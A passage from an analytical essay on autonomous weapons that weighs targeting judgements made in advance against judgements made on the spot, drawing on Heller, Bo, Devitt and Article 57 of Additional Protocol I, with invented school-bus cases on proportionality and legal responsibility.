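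Ding recommends that developers release software in small steps and revise it with its users, and he cites software upgrades during the 2021 evacuation of Kabul as a success. He makes a strong case for involving users early, but the evidence for changing weapons rapidly is weaker, because running an airlift is a different task from choosing targets, and an incomplete software change during the 1991 Gulf War helped cause the Patriot failure at Dhahran. The Army modified the Patriot's software six times during that war. Two decades later, according to DOT&E, a user test of a single Patriot software version lasted from May 2012 to January 2013.

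During the Red Sea fighting, the US Navy made 55 quick updates in 15 months, or about one every eight days. That rate does not show how large the updates were or how thoroughly the Navy tested them. Wrecks of the V2U drone in Ukraine give a rough idea of how quickly Russia changed it. Within a year of fielding the drone, Russian engineers seem to have removed the last chance for a person to approve a target. The wrecks do not show how often the engineers changed the recognition software or how long they tested it.

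Some changes need less testing than others. Switching off a type of target or shrinking the search area may let enemies escape, but it is unlikely to put new groups of civilians at risk. Adding a type of target or lowering a threshold can put new groups at risk, which is a reason to test those changes for longer. This distinction is less useful in air defence, where people can also die if the system ignores a real missile.

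A finished update also has to reach the weapons. In 1991 delivery took ten days, and crews then had to shut down each Patriot for an hour or two to install the update. In a swarm, some drones may miss an update. If 60 drones have a new rule for dividing up targets and 40 still have the old one, two drones may attack the same lorry. The same might happen when a broken link splits the swarm.

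## Is judgement in advance as good as judgement on the spot?

An engineer who sets a threshold months before a mission can take a week over it and ask colleagues to check it, but cannot know who will be on the road when the weapon flies over. A soldier on that road can see who is there, but may be terrified and have one second to decide. Whether time to think matters more than knowledge of the situation depends on how well people judge under fire and how well planners can predict what a weapon will encounter.

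### The case for deciding early

People who decide early, like the staff who approved the F-16's target, can check one another's work without being under fire.

In *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, the legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller uses this difference to defend autonomous weapons. He thinks critics compare the machine with an imaginary soldier who sees accurately, reasons clearly and controls fear and anger. The table gives some of the research he cites on how people actually perform.

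| Who took part | What affected them | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Norwegian military cadets | Extreme lack of sleep | 59% were willing to obey an order to shoot at people whom nobody could positively identify as combatants |
| Police officers | High anxiety | Wrong decisions about whether to shoot almost doubled, to nearly 20% |
| American military cadets | Seeing pictures of Middle Eastern men in traditional clothing | They mistook tools for guns more often |
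| Students | Holding a gun instead of a ball | They were more likely to see guns in other people's hands |
| US Army Rangers and Navy SEALs | Simulated combat with little sleep and extreme weather | Their memory, reasoning and reactions suffered more than they would from drunkenness |
| Patriot operators | Misleading information early in an aircraft's track | They relied on it more than on the same information later, and misidentified aircraft |

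These are experiments and exercises, and some of the participants were not soldiers, but real combat is unlikely to make people calmer.

Better training may not solve the problem. In one study that Heller describes, naval air-defence officers judged the threat from approaching aircraft in six realistic 18-minute scenarios. Experienced officers made the same errors as trainees. A US Army review found that techniques for correcting such errors, like considering the opposite of what one is about to do, take time that soldiers in combat may not have.

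Heller argues that a person who supervises an autonomous weapon has the same weaknesses and some extra ones. Supervisors tend to trust a machine too much, but may trust it too little if someone warns them about its mistakes. They also find it hard to stay alert for hours and then react within seconds. He thinks a person cannot control the targeting of a whole swarm.

Heller prefers what the engineer M. L. Cummings calls meaningful human certification. Before a mission, people choose a lawful target or class of targets and make sure that the weapon can attack it at least as well as soldiers could. They do this in what Heller calls "the cooler moments before combat begins", when they can reason slowly and consult others.

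### Mistakes that people also make in an office

Most of Heller's evidence shows that people who have to decide under pressure often judge badly. It does not show that programmers and planners judge well. Heller infers that they do from psychological research suggesting that slow, deliberate thinking produces fewer errors than quick intuition, though he accepts that deliberate thinking does not prevent every error.

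Some of his own examples involve mistakes that a calm person could make. In a scenario from the research organisation RAND, a commander learns that three enemy officials are in a white Jeep with a black roof. A drone destroys a Jeep that fits the description and kills civilians, because most cars in the area look like that. An engineer who never asks how many civilian vehicles fit a target profile makes the same mistake, but has more time to work out the number.

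Early beliefs can also mislead people later. In 2021 an American drone strike on a car in Kabul killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The military had expected a suicide attack in that place from a car of the same make and model, and the operators discounted signs that they had the wrong car. If an autonomous weapon had been looking for the same car, nobody would have been watching who could have had doubts, but the people watching in Kabul did not doubt enough to stop the strike.

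Marta Bo's 2025 reply to Heller, *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, argues that nobody can cleanly separate human errors from machine errors. People choose the training data, the labels and the target profiles, and software in turn influences what people decide. Bo cites a press report on Lavender, a system that Israel used in Gaza to mark people as possible targets. One source said that staff spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, mainly to check that the target was male. If Lavender had marked the wrong man, the software, the people who built it and the person who checked the target would all have contributed to the mistake.

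Assumptions built into software can last much longer than a soldier's anger. Bo gives the example of a rule that counts regularly changing phone numbers, along with other signs, as evidence that someone may be a combatant. People in a war zone might also change numbers because they have lost their phones or fled their homes, which someone writing the rule in an office might overlook. A prejudiced rule can endanger more people than a prejudiced soldier because it applies to everyone the software examines, not only those one soldier meets.

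Bo also points out that there are no good statistics on how often people make mistakes in targeting. Without them, nobody can show that a weapon performs at least as well as soldiers, as Cummings's certification requires. This is a serious problem for Heller, but his critics cannot show that soldiers do better either. Bo's point about mixed errors is a less serious problem for Heller, who is mainly comparing people who decide early with people who decide late, and who agrees that people are behind the machine's behaviour.

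Having many reviewers can also make people careless. Bo quotes the legal scholar Oona Hathaway and the journalist Azmat Khan, who describe how everyone involved in a mistaken air strike can believe somebody else was at fault. A lawyer may assume the engineers tested a recogniser in snow, while the engineers assume the lawyer has ruled out winter missions. Extra reviewers help only if each checks something and knows what the others have left unchecked.

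### Experiments on instructing machines

Experiments with people who instruct machines in advance come closer to the planner's position than Heller's studies of frightened or exhausted people do, but the experiments have had mixed results. In *PNAS* in 2019, Celso de Melo and colleagues found that people cooperated more when they instructed a machine beforehand to act for them. In *Nature* in 2025, Nils Köbis and colleagues found that people behaved more dishonestly when they could give a machine vague instructions.

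Neither team studied lethal force, so the results may not carry over to weapons. People who cooperate with a stranger in an experiment may feel no goodwill towards an enemy. But the two findings are compatible, and together they suggest that the form of an instruction matters as well as its timing. A planner who must write down how close to a clinic a weapon may strike has to think about the clinic, while a commander who tells a swarm to "clear the district" can leave that limit to the software and never learn what it was.

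### Combining early and late control

Armed forces can use both judgement in advance and judgement on the spot. *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (2023), by van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues at the Dutch research institute TNO, distinguishes prior control from real-time control. People exercise prior control before the situation that calls for judgement arises, and real-time control while it is unfolding. Prior control allows more time for moral thought, but the earlier people decide, the less accurate their information about the situation will be. Real-time control can draw on current information if the decision-maker receives it in time to use it.

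Van Diggelen and colleagues recommend making as many moral decisions as possible in advance and keeping real-time control for last-minute changes. They illustrate several arrangements with an unarmed surveillance drone that may invade civilians' privacy by flying low. The table applies the same arrangements to an armed drone.

| Arrangement | Before the mission | During the mission | Main weakness |
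|---|---|---|---|
| Prior control | People forbid strikes near civilians | The drone follows the rule | Its sensors may miss the civilians |
| Real-time control | People prepare a supervisor to take over | The supervisor intervenes on seeing civilians | The supervisor may be too slow or lose the link |
| Both | People forbid strikes near civilians | A person also confirms each strike | The person may approve strikes without thinking |
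| Handover by the machine | People define which situations need a human decision | The drone alerts a person when it detects one | The drone may fail to detect the situation |

Van Diggelen and colleagues say prior control works only if people can predict the moral context accurately enough. How well people can predict it is a better test than lead time alone. The naval gun system Goalkeeper fires by itself at fast incoming missiles over open water, where targets are easy to identify and falling debris does less harm. Its designers could predict that situation years in advance.

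They could not have done so for another case in the same chapter, which comes from an American colonel who fought in Afghanistan. Taliban fighters are shooting from the roof of a small apartment building, and there may be families inside. The soldiers can destroy the building, go in after the fighters, or withdraw. The right choice depends on who is in the building, which planners at headquarters cannot know. But prior control can include deciding to leave a question to someone on the spot, so the planners could still require a person's approval before any weapon destroys an apartment building.

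Van Diggelen and colleagues also asked eight soldiers to work with robots in virtual reality. The soldiers walked on a treadmill through a town where an explosion had hit a block of flats, and dog-shaped robots helped with the search. Some participants said human control was important but should not mean approving many of the robots' actions, because that would add to their workload. They also felt less in control when a robot was out of sight and they did not know what it was doing.

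The researchers suggest that more prior control could reduce the workload. That seems plausible, but they had not yet tested it. The trial was small, the robots had no weapons, and soldiers may feel in control when they are not. More planning would also do little about the second complaint, since a soldier may know exactly what a robot is allowed to do and still not know what it is doing behind a wall.

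If jamming cuts a drone off from the person who was supposed to confirm each strike, any further strikes depend only on decisions people made earlier. Planners should therefore let the drone continue without a link only if they would accept the mission on those decisions alone.

### Advance control directives

In *Meaningful Human Command* (2023), the philosopher S. Kate Devitt proposes a formal document called an advance control directive. A commander would sign it before a mission to authorise what an autonomous system may do while nobody can intervene.

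She has in mind three situations that are hard for a person to supervise. A swarm contains too many machines to follow, and a cyber defence acts too fast. When a vessel spends weeks on underwater surveillance, so little happens that its supervisor stops paying attention. Commanders would therefore rehearse in simulations that run at a human pace. The simulations would slow down the cyber defence until commanders could follow each step, and speed up the voyage until events came often enough to hold their attention.

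Lawyers, engineers, simulation specialists and experienced operators would help the commander to work through possible events and revise the plan. The finished directive would cover:

- the system's abilities and weaknesses, and the terrain and weather it can cope with
- the missions it may carry out, and the legal obligations that apply
- the commander's goals, values and attitude to risk
- who is responsible for each function, from the manufacturer to troops near the machine
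- safety procedures, the recovery of damaged machines, and the records to keep for a later review

The plan would also have to deal with failures to act. Devitt asks whether an uncrewed naval vessel should help citizens on a stranded boat if doing so would reveal its position. She thinks a state that believes it can justify using an autonomous weapon should write the justification down where others can examine it, but she does not claim that a directive makes a weapon acceptable.

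Devitt takes the idea from medicine. Since the 1970s, patients have used advance care directives to refuse treatments such as tube feeding in case they later become unable to decide for themselves. A directive carries more legal weight if the patient was well informed and discussed it with doctors over time. Devitt would apply the same standard to commanders, so a commander's directive would carry less weight if they signed it without learning how often a recogniser flags civilian vehicles.

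Devitt acknowledges a lot of evidence that advance care directives fail to improve the outcomes that matter, though they have helped in some cases, such as for patients with dementia. Illnesses change quickly, and patients struggle to imagine what they will want. Military plans have similar problems. Devitt mentions the battle of Goose Green in the Falklands War, where a detailed, phased plan nearly led British forces to disaster.

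She replies that machines, unlike people, can be restricted to a few functions and will not change their minds. But flexibility is useful when a directive does not fit the situation. A doctor or relative reading a patient's instructions can consider what the patient would have wanted in circumstances the patient did not foresee. A weapon without a communications link cannot query its commander, so it will carry out a bad instruction as reliably as a good one.

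The two cases also differ morally, because a commander binds other people, including civilians who never agreed to it, and not just herself as a patient does. Devitt considers the related objection that commanders take no personal risk by signing. She answers that they may face legal consequences and moral injury, the psychological harm people can suffer after taking part in something they believe was wrong. These risks give commanders good reason to be careful, but they do not give them the authority over civilians that a patient has over her own body.

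A patient may choose a dangerous operation because she is the one who might die, whereas a commander's directive can endanger other people. Devitt expects each commander's attitude to risk to affect what the machines may do, so two commanders with the same drones might expose the same village to different dangers. Soldiers on the spot also differ in their attitudes to risk, but a directive could apply one commander's attitude to hundreds of machines. The medical analogy is useful for deciding how a commander should prepare and what the commander should know. Any right to endanger other people must come from elsewhere, such as the laws of war and a just reason for fighting.

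### Can people write moral judgement down as rules?

The philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser object that moral judgement cannot be turned into a set of rules. If they are right, engineers could never write rules that worked well in every situation, however much time they had.

Heller discusses a case in which a soldier comes across children pointing realistic toy guns while their frightened mother looks on. A weapon programmed to fire at anyone who points a gun would kill the children. An exception for children would protect them, but it would also cover a 15-year-old with a real rifle. An engineer could add an exception for toys, then one for real guns that look like toys, and still not capture what a sensible adult would see in the mother's face. Heller accepts that a machine is unlikely to get such cases right, but adds that an exhausted recruit who has just lost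 a friend may also get them wrong.

One reply is that planners can manage without rules for the whole of morality if they use autonomous weapons only where few hard questions arise, as in defence against missiles or attacks on submarines. This works for a deep-water mine, but it does not justify using autonomous weapons in towns, where hard questions are common.

Another reply is that engineers can train a model on examples of good judgement instead of writing rules. But a label records a verdict without the reasons for it, and the model may learn from the background instead, as with the tanks on sand. Van Diggelen and colleagues discuss machines that would make moral decisions with a computational model of morality, and report general agreement that the technology is at an early stage. They say that people might indirectly control such a machine if all its values came from people, but that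 it would need especially thorough evaluation.

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser's objection therefore matters little for a gun that fires at missiles over open sea, but a great deal for a drone that has to identify whether a man on a street is fighting, surrendering or carrying a ladder.

### The chance to hold fire

Even if a planner could foresee every situation, something might be lost when nobody is present at the strike. The philosopher Alex Leveringhaus, whom Heller quotes, argues that an enemy is still "a fellow human being with one life to live". He wants a person at the point of attack to remain free not to pull the trigger. Christof Heyns, a former UN expert on unlawful killings, similarly held that a human being should make a new decision each time, even if a machine would be more accurate.

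A soldier may correctly identify an enemy he can legally shoot, and let him go because he is young or running away. A planner can forbid attacks on retreating troops in general, but cannot take pity on a particular man months before he comes into view. A commander can refuse to launch the weapon, but that spares everyone in the area, including those who are about to attack. This argument for judgement on the spot does not assume that soldiers make fewer mistakes.

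Heller replies that the law does not require soldiers to spare a combatant they may lawfully attack. Leveringhaus agrees that holding fire is sometimes morally desirable but not obligatory. Heller also thinks that fear and anger do more harm in combat than compassion does good, and that compassion can have bad results. He considers the argument out of date because artillery and bomber crews never see the people they kill.

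His last point is strong against anyone who objects only to autonomous weapons. But it may equally be a reason to worry about artillery, and it does not apply to a drone pilot with clear video. Compassion and anger are harder to compare. Armies may investigate a massacre, but a soldier who quietly lets someone go may leave no record, so it is hard to know how many lives such decisions save.

The freedom to hold fire is also worth little if people cannot use it. The Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado had a minute, a misleading screen and training that told them to fire early. A swarm commander with six seconds for each drone would hardly have time to notice a person, let alone feel pity. Keeping someone at the point of attack to allow for mercy therefore means giving them usable information and enough time, and accepting that some enemies will escape. The legal duty to call off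 an attack that proves unlawful is a separate reason to keep someone there.

### Are the machine's decisions only earlier human ones?

Michael Robillard, another philosopher, claims that what people call the machine's decisions are only the earlier decisions of the humans behind it. Heller similarly argues that an autonomous weapon carries out targeting rules that people gave it before activation, so when it kills, the people who chose what it would attack made the decision to kill.

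This is convincing for simple weapons. Van Diggelen and colleagues say that a guided torpedo carries out a decision people made when they fired it. They are less sure about a mine that explodes when it recognises a certain type of ship by its sound, or an uncrewed vessel that attacks whatever it classifies as a threat. They see a spectrum between carrying out a moral decision and making one, and think it takes expert judgement to say how much freedom a machine has to interpret its orders.

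The earlier decision is harder to find when a weapon uses a trained model. Suppose a recogniser flags a muddy school bus as a tank. Engineers chose the model, annotators labelled the images and a commander launched the weapon, but none of them decided that muddy buses were targets. Heller quotes the legal scholar Tim McFarland, who says that such a machine still operates in accordance with its programming, even if nobody could have foreseen what it would do. That is a good reason not to treat the weapon as an independent agent, but it does not show that anyone considered muddy buses in advance.

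A swarm can produce a strike that nobody chose even if all its rules are clear. In the earlier example of drones that bid for targets, the second drone arrived while people were helping the wounded, and nobody had decided to attack those people.

Robillard could reply that people decided to release a swarm whose behaviour they could not fully predict, and so accepted the risk of such a strike. Soldiers already do something similar. Heller points to barrage fire, which covers an area without being aimed at a particular target, and to the Mark 46 torpedo, which has been in service since the 1960s and attacks any submarine it finds within range. But accepting a risk is different from choosing the strike that results. People can accept a risk responsibly only if they have some idea of its size. An artillery crew knows where its shells should land and roughly when, but the people who release a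 swarm for an hour may not know where it will strike or how its rules will interact if the link breaks.

Robillard's claim therefore still explains where a weapon's behaviour comes from, but it does not establish that judgement in advance is good enough. If anything, it is a reason to expect more of the people who work early, because if a strike is really their decision, they need to know what they are deciding. An annotator who labels pictures of lorries, unaware that the pictures will be used to train a weapon, contributes to a strike without making a moral judgement about it.

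## Does the law of armed conflict allow judgement in advance?

No rule in the law of armed conflict specifies whether a person must judge each target at the moment of the strike or may rely on a judgement made at launch for as long as the weapon keeps flying. Lawyers on both sides therefore argue from rules that diplomats wrote in the 1970s with commanders, gunners and pilots in mind. The most important is Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions.

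### What Article 57 requires

Article 57 lists the precautions armed forces must take to protect civilians. The table shows how each duty applies when the last human decision is to launch the weapon.

| Duty | What it involves for such a weapon |
|---|---|
| Take constant care to spare civilians in all military operations | People have to plan for the whole flight, not only the strike |
| Do everything feasible to verify that targets are military | Staff can check the area before launch, but only the software checks the particular target |
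| Choose weapons and tactics that minimise civilian harm | The commander has to compare the weapon with others, including those a person controls |
| Do not launch an attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive | The commander has to estimate the harm from strikes on targets that nobody has found yet |
| Cancel or suspend an attack that proves unlawful | Someone needs a link to the weapon, or the software has to abort |
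| Warn civilians if circumstances permit | The warning has to cover the whole area and period |
| Choose the least dangerous of several similar objectives | Planners can rank types of target, but the software compares the particular ones |

The duties to verify targets, choose weapons carefully and refrain from excessive attacks bind "those who plan or decide upon an attack". Jensen (2020), in *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict*, describes how diplomats argued over this phrase. The Swiss delegation feared it would burden junior soldiers with decisions that belonged to their superiors, and several others agreed. But most delegations wanted one rule for every situation, including close combat, where a junior officer may have to make serious decisions about civilians.

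The word "plan" supports the view that judgement can be made in advance, since people plan before they act. Jensen extends responsibility under the article further, to people who research, produce, review and approve weapons, but the text gives less support for this. The Swiss objection was about how far down the ranks the duty should reach, not how far back in time. An engineer who sets a confidence threshold in 2026 is not planning any particular attack and cannot verify a target in a war that starts in 2036. The commander who launches the weapon does decide upon an attack, but may never have seen the threshold. Whether either could be guilty of a war crime is a separate question.

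The duty to cancel or suspend is worded differently. An attack "shall be cancelled or suspended" if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the civilian harm would be excessive. The clause does not specify who must act, so it seems to cover anyone able to stop the attack. But if a drone has no radio link, the problem may never become apparent to anyone, and a government could argue that the duty never arises.

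Jensen accepts that people cannot call back some attacks, such as missile or artillery fire, once they have started. He quotes the analysts Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, who point out that this has been true since the first person threw a rock in anger. But he also holds that every autonomous weapon must be able to cancel or suspend an attack in response to evidence from outside or from its own sensors. The two views are compatible if flight time matters. Little can change while a shell is in the air, but a drone that searches for hours is more like a patrol. A patrol that could not receive new orders or notice a mistake would endanger everyone it met.

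The United States, Israel, Turkey, India, Pakistan and Iran are not parties to the Protocol, while Russia, Ukraine, China and the United Kingdom are. The Harpy and the Kargu-2 therefore both come from countries outside the treaty. Being outside it makes less difference if Article 57 is customary law, as Schmitt and Thurnher (2013) treat it in *Out of the Loop*. Customary law binds states because they generally follow it and accept it as an obligation. Both taught at the US Naval War College, so this view is not limited to the treaty's supporters. A state outside the treaty can still dispute whether custom matches the treaty's exact wording, which matters for arguments that depend on a phrase like "plan or decide upon".

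### Setting a limit on civilian harm before launch

Proportionality is the hardest duty to carry out in advance, because someone has to weigh expected civilian harm against expected military advantage. Schmitt and Thurnher suggest that a person could weigh the two beforehand and program a limit on civilian harm for each type of target. They think one civilian death would generally be a reasonable limit for an enemy tank during intense fighting. If destroying a tank would not justify any civilian deaths at that stage of the war, the commander would not launch a weapon with that setting.

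Software could plausibly estimate the civilian harm from an attack. American forces already have a standard method for this, based on the weapon's precision and blast, the construction of nearby buildings and the likelihood that people are inside. The estimate determines how senior the approving officer must be, but that officer still has to decide whether the harm is excessive.

Military advantage is harder to program because it depends on the situation. A tank that is firing on friendly troops is a more valuable target than one far from the front. Destroying a headquarters at the cost of five civilian lives may bring a large advantage early in a war and a much smaller one when the enemy is close to defeat. Schmitt and Thurnher therefore say that the limit on civilian harm must be either very conservative or adjustable. People could adjust it before launch or by radio during the flight.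 Later software might adjust it by itself, for instance by raising it if it found a concentration of tanks. In 2013 they doubted that machines would soon assess military advantage well on their own.

They do not think the limit has to be exact. The Red Cross commentary on the Protocol allows commanders a "fairly broad margin of judgment", and the legal test is whether a decision was reasonable at the time. If an attacker reasonably expects five civilian deaths and fifteen occur, the attack is lawful as long as five would not have been excessive.

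Nathan Wood (2026), in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, relies on the same principle, which lawyers call the Rendulic Rule. Lothar Rendulic was a German general who devastated northern Norway in 1944 because he expected Soviet troops to pursue him. Although they did not, an American tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted him on that charge because his decision had been reasonable given the information he had. By the same reasoning, a commander who launches an autonomous weapon should be judged on what was reasonably knowable at launch, and is not responsible for hitting a bus that nobody could have expected.

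*Adapting the Law of Armed Conflict to Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Anderson, Reisner and Waxman, 2014) describes a possible design in which the weapon attacks by itself if its estimate of civilian harm is below a set level, and otherwise waits for a person's permission. This resembles the American practice of sending riskier attacks to more senior officers. Asking for permission requires a radio link, which could fail, so engineers would have to program the weapon not to attack if it receives no reply.

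All these proposals assume the limit measures the right thing. Suppose it allows one expected death per strike, and the software calculates a 3% chance that a nearby vehicle is a bus carrying 30 children. The expected number of deaths is 0.03 × 30 = 0.9, so the weapon may fire. A commander who set the limit at one may have pictured a single passer-by, not a small chance of killing 30 children. An additional limit on the worst plausible outcome would stop this strike.

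The weapon also has to be able to count passengers. Anderson and colleagues wrote in 2014 that no existing weapon could assess civilian status or estimate harm as part of its own targeting decisions. If the software cannot tell a full bus from an empty lorry, the limit will not protect the passengers. A planner who doubts the software could use a cruder rule, such as never firing if another vehicle is within 100 metres. The weapon would attack fewer targets, but it would only have to measure distance.

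### When a less accurate weapon is the worse choice

Article 57 may sometimes favour an autonomous weapon. Wood imagines an enemy headquarters in a city, with five to ten civilians inside and an office building next door. The headquarters is so important that up to 20 civilian deaths would be proportionate. A guided bomb would kill everyone inside. A small armed drone that recognises uniforms and weapons would kill the soldiers and three to five civilians, because it sometimes mistakes a mop for a rifle or a telephone receiver for a pistol. Wood concludes that the commander may not choose the bomb, because the duty to minimise civilian harm requires the drone.

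The comparison of deaths supports Wood, but it is less clear that the drone's mistakes count as incidental harm. The bomb kills a cleaner who happens to be near its target, whereas the drone selects the cleaner as a target. Wood replies that the drone is not an agent and cannot target anyone in the legal sense, and that the commander is attacking the headquarters in both cases. But the Protocol requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian when in doubt, and Schmitt and Thurnher say that a weapon should not fire if the uncertainty would make a reasonable attacker hold back. A soldier who knew that he often mistook mops for rifles would have to look again before firing, and it is hard to see why a commander who knows the same about a drone should have a weaker duty.

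The example also makes the commander's task fairly easy, because people have chosen one building and know roughly who works there and what destroying it is worth. A commander who sends a weapon to search a road for hours knows none of this, so a pre-set limit that would work for the headquarters could fail on the road.

The duty to choose the less harmful weapon can also rule out using an autonomous one. According to Schmitt and Thurnher, a commander may not use an autonomous weapon if one under human control would cause less civilian harm, with the same chance of success and no significant extra risk to its operator. They also say the commander must first send a surveillance drone if that is feasible and could narrow down where the enemy is. Their reading therefore permits judgement in advance only after the commander has compared the available weapons and taken feasible steps to locate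 the enemy.

### The case for judging each attack

The International Committee of the Red Cross reads the same rules more strictly. In papers that Jensen quotes, it says that the people who plan, decide on and carry out attacks must make "context-specific judgements" about distinction, proportionality and precautions, and that any AI in a weapon must allow them to do so. A general setting cannot meet this requirement if the context is unknown when someone chooses the setting. On ethical grounds, the Red Cross also wants a close connection between what the user intends and what the weapon does in a specific attack.

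The proportionality rule gives this reading some support. It compares the harm expected from "an attack" with a "concrete and direct" military advantage, and the advantage of destroying some tank somewhere in the next five days is hardly concrete. However, the Red Cross's list includes those who carry out attacks, while the duties to verify and refrain mention only those who plan or decide on them. Jensen also finds no clear requirement for human judgement in the text. In his view, the rules require an analysis but don't specify who or what must perform it.

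Kalpouzos (2020) argues in *Double Elevation* that judgement in battle "cannot be conclusively determined a priori", meaning before the situation exists. He draws on the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who criticised early AI research for assuming that people could write down everything they know as symbols and rules. Dreyfus argued that much of what people know comes from having a body, needs and a place in society. Kalpouzos thinks machine learning has the same defect, because it imitates human responses without the experience behind them.

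He also cites the legal scholar Adil Haque, who says that disagreements about proportionality are about substance, not vague wording. Two officers may agree on every fact about a strike and still disagree about whether five deaths would be excessive. A better definition would not settle that, so an engineer who enters a number takes a side in a moral dispute.

This is a strong argument against leaving the weighing to software, but a weaker one against a person who sets a very low limit for one mission. That person has also taken a side, as any commander must, and if the limit is written down, others can at least see which side it was. Kalpouzos argues more about what the law ought to protect than about the wording of Article 57. He also warns that keeping a person in the loop achieves little if that person has begun to think like the machine, so he would hardly be satisfied with an officer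 who approves each strike in a few seconds.

Those who think the law permits judgement in advance can best reply that armed forces have always attacked without seeing the target at the last moment, and that states have not agreed to forbid this. Jensen reports that Greece and Germany told the Geneva group in 2019 that the law requires some human control over the selection of targets. The United Kingdom answered that control builds up through many safeguards over a weapon's life, and that direct human involvement in every action may not be practical or desirable. The Pentagon's top lawyer said that human control can be useful but is not an end in itself. Because states are so divided, it is difficult to claim that customary law already requires a person to judge each strike.

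Anderson and colleagues add that automation can shorten the time between identifying a target and hitting it, which gives civilians less time to wander into danger. This is a benefit, but the time between the last human judgement and the strike can still be long. An autonomous weapon may hit a lorry two seconds after finding it, even if nobody has considered who uses the road for five hours.

The Red Cross's supporters also have a good reply to the Rendulic Rule. Rendulic could not know what the Soviet army would do, but a commander who releases a weapon for days without a link has chosen not to know what happens next, and that choice falls under the duty to select weapons with care. Jensen himself quotes a passage that supports them from *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, a non-binding guide to the law of cyber operations by a group of experts that included him. The manual interprets "constant care"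 as a duty that continues throughout an operation, which for cyber operations requires people to stay aware of the situation at all times, not only while they prepare.

### The school bus

A commander launches a loitering weapon with no radio link to search ten kilometres of road for a type of army lorry that carries rockets. The pre-set limit is one civilian death per strike, and a surveillance drone has just shown that no civilians are near the road. Later, a school bus with 30 children drives into the area and stops beside a rocket lorry.

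In this invented case, the weapon does not fire if its software recognises the bus and estimates the number of passengers correctly. If the software instead mistakes the bus for an empty vehicle, the weapon attacks the lorry and kills the children on the bus. The lawfulness of the launch depends largely on how long the weapon was meant to stay active, because the bus normally uses the road at 8:00 and 14:00 on weekdays.

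| Time active | Regular bus journeys in that time | What the commander could know at launch |
|---|---|---|
| Five minutes | None | Who is on the road now |
| Five hours | One | The bus timetable and the likely movements of troops |
| Five days | Nine | The timetable, but little about the fighting by Friday |

With five minutes, the two readings nearly agree. The commander has just looked at the road, so a bus at 11:03 is a surprise. Schmitt and Thurnher would probably call the launch reasonable if tests had given good reason to trust the software. The Red Cross could accept that a person had judged this road at this time, even though nobody had picked out the particular lorry.

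Even under the permissive reading, a commander who ignored the bus timetable when planning a five-hour search would be at fault. A reasonable commander would end the search at 13:30 or program a pause around 14:00. If the bus then came an hour late, the launch might still be lawful under that reading. Supporters of the restrictive reading would answer that a pause doesn't account for changes in the lorry's military value. By 15:00 the front may have moved, and the lorry may be out of rockets and driving away. Someone with current information would have to decide whether destroying it was still worth any risk to civilians.

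The five-day launch is hard to defend even on Schmitt and Thurnher's terms. Nobody can adjust the limit without a link, and a low limit does not help if the software miscounts. With nine bus journeys, the weapon is likely to encounter a bus, and Monday's estimate of military advantage may no longer hold by Friday. Wood, too, accepts that a weapon without limits on time and area could endanger large areas. The Harpy's nine hours in the air would not be enough for such a mission, but a drone could land and wait beside the road. A five-day launch would be easier to justify in a patch of sea that civilian ships avoid, because much less could change there.

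The result also depends on whether the five days count as one attack or many. Article 49 of the Protocol defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary". Wood argues that a weapon cannot perform acts, so only the people who decide to deploy it are attacking, and everything after the launch is a process, like the flight of a guided missile. This argument identifies who is attacking but does not limit how long one attack can last.

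Suppose the weapon destroys ten lorries in five days. If the whole launch counts as one attack, the commander can weigh the total advantage of all ten strikes against the total expected harm. Nine strikes on an empty road would then help to justify a tenth beside a school. If each strike counts as a separate attack, each must be proportionate by itself, which better protects the children at the school. But the commander would then have decided on ten attacks before any of the lorries appeared, and could have weighed the tenth only through a setting that applied to every strike.

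Article 51 of the Protocol offers a partial guide. It forbids bombardments that treat several clearly separate military objectives in a town as if they were one. The rule concerns separation in space, but its reasoning also applies to time, since lumping targets together hides the danger to the people between them. By that reasoning, a launch remains one attack only while the facts that justified it still hold, including who uses the road, who controls it and how valuable the lorries are. The five-minute launch passes this test. The five-hour launch may pass if the staff planned around the bus and the front did not move. On the five-day launch, the facts would probably stop being true long before the weapon ran out of fuel or battery, and the commander would need to make a new decision or have the weapon stop.

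Governments could reject this test, because the Protocol does not contain it. They would then need another way to prevent a single launch order from covering a week of strikes. A time limit alone would be simpler to enforce, but it would treat an empty stretch of sea the same as a route children take to school.

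## Who answers for a death caused by software written earlier?

In an invented case, a commander sends 30 drones to search a valley road for tanks. One drone's recogniser gives a high score to a muddy bus, and the drone attacks it and kills 11 passengers. Investigators find that five people contributed to the strike.

| Person | Time before the strike | What the person did |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | 8 seconds | Received an alert while supervising all 30 drones, and did not stop the attack |
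| Commander | 1 hour | Launched the drones in conditions that the manual allowed |
| Approving official | 2 years | Approved the weapon after reading a summary of the tests |
| Tester | 3 years | Noted extra false alarms with muddy vehicles, but the summary left this out |
| Programmer | 4 years | Lowered the confidence threshold so that the drones would miss fewer tanks |

The war began a year before the strike, so the last three people in the table did their work in peacetime.

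A court might find none of the five guilty of a war crime. *Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Bo, Bruun and Boulanin, 2022) lists what a prosecutor has to prove: conduct by a human being, a serious violation of the law of armed conflict, a guilty state of mind, and a recognised way of taking part in the crime. Two treaties define the relevant crimes differently. Additional Protocol I covers unlawful attacks that cause death or serious injury. The Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that set up the International Criminal Court (ICC), covers directing an attack against civilians even if nobody is hurt.

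Nobody in the bus strike set out to attack civilians, so it does not fit either definition neatly. It looks more like an indiscriminate attack, one that fails to distinguish civilians from military targets. Bo points out in *Three Individual Criminal Responsibility Gaps with Autonomous Weapon Systems* that neither treaty defines indiscriminate attack as a separate crime. The ICC and the United Nations tribunal for the former Yugoslavia have prosecuted indiscriminate attacks as attacks on civilians. But guilt is harder to prove in these cases, because a person who attacks indiscriminately usually risks civilians' lives without wanting to kill them.

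### The operator and the commander

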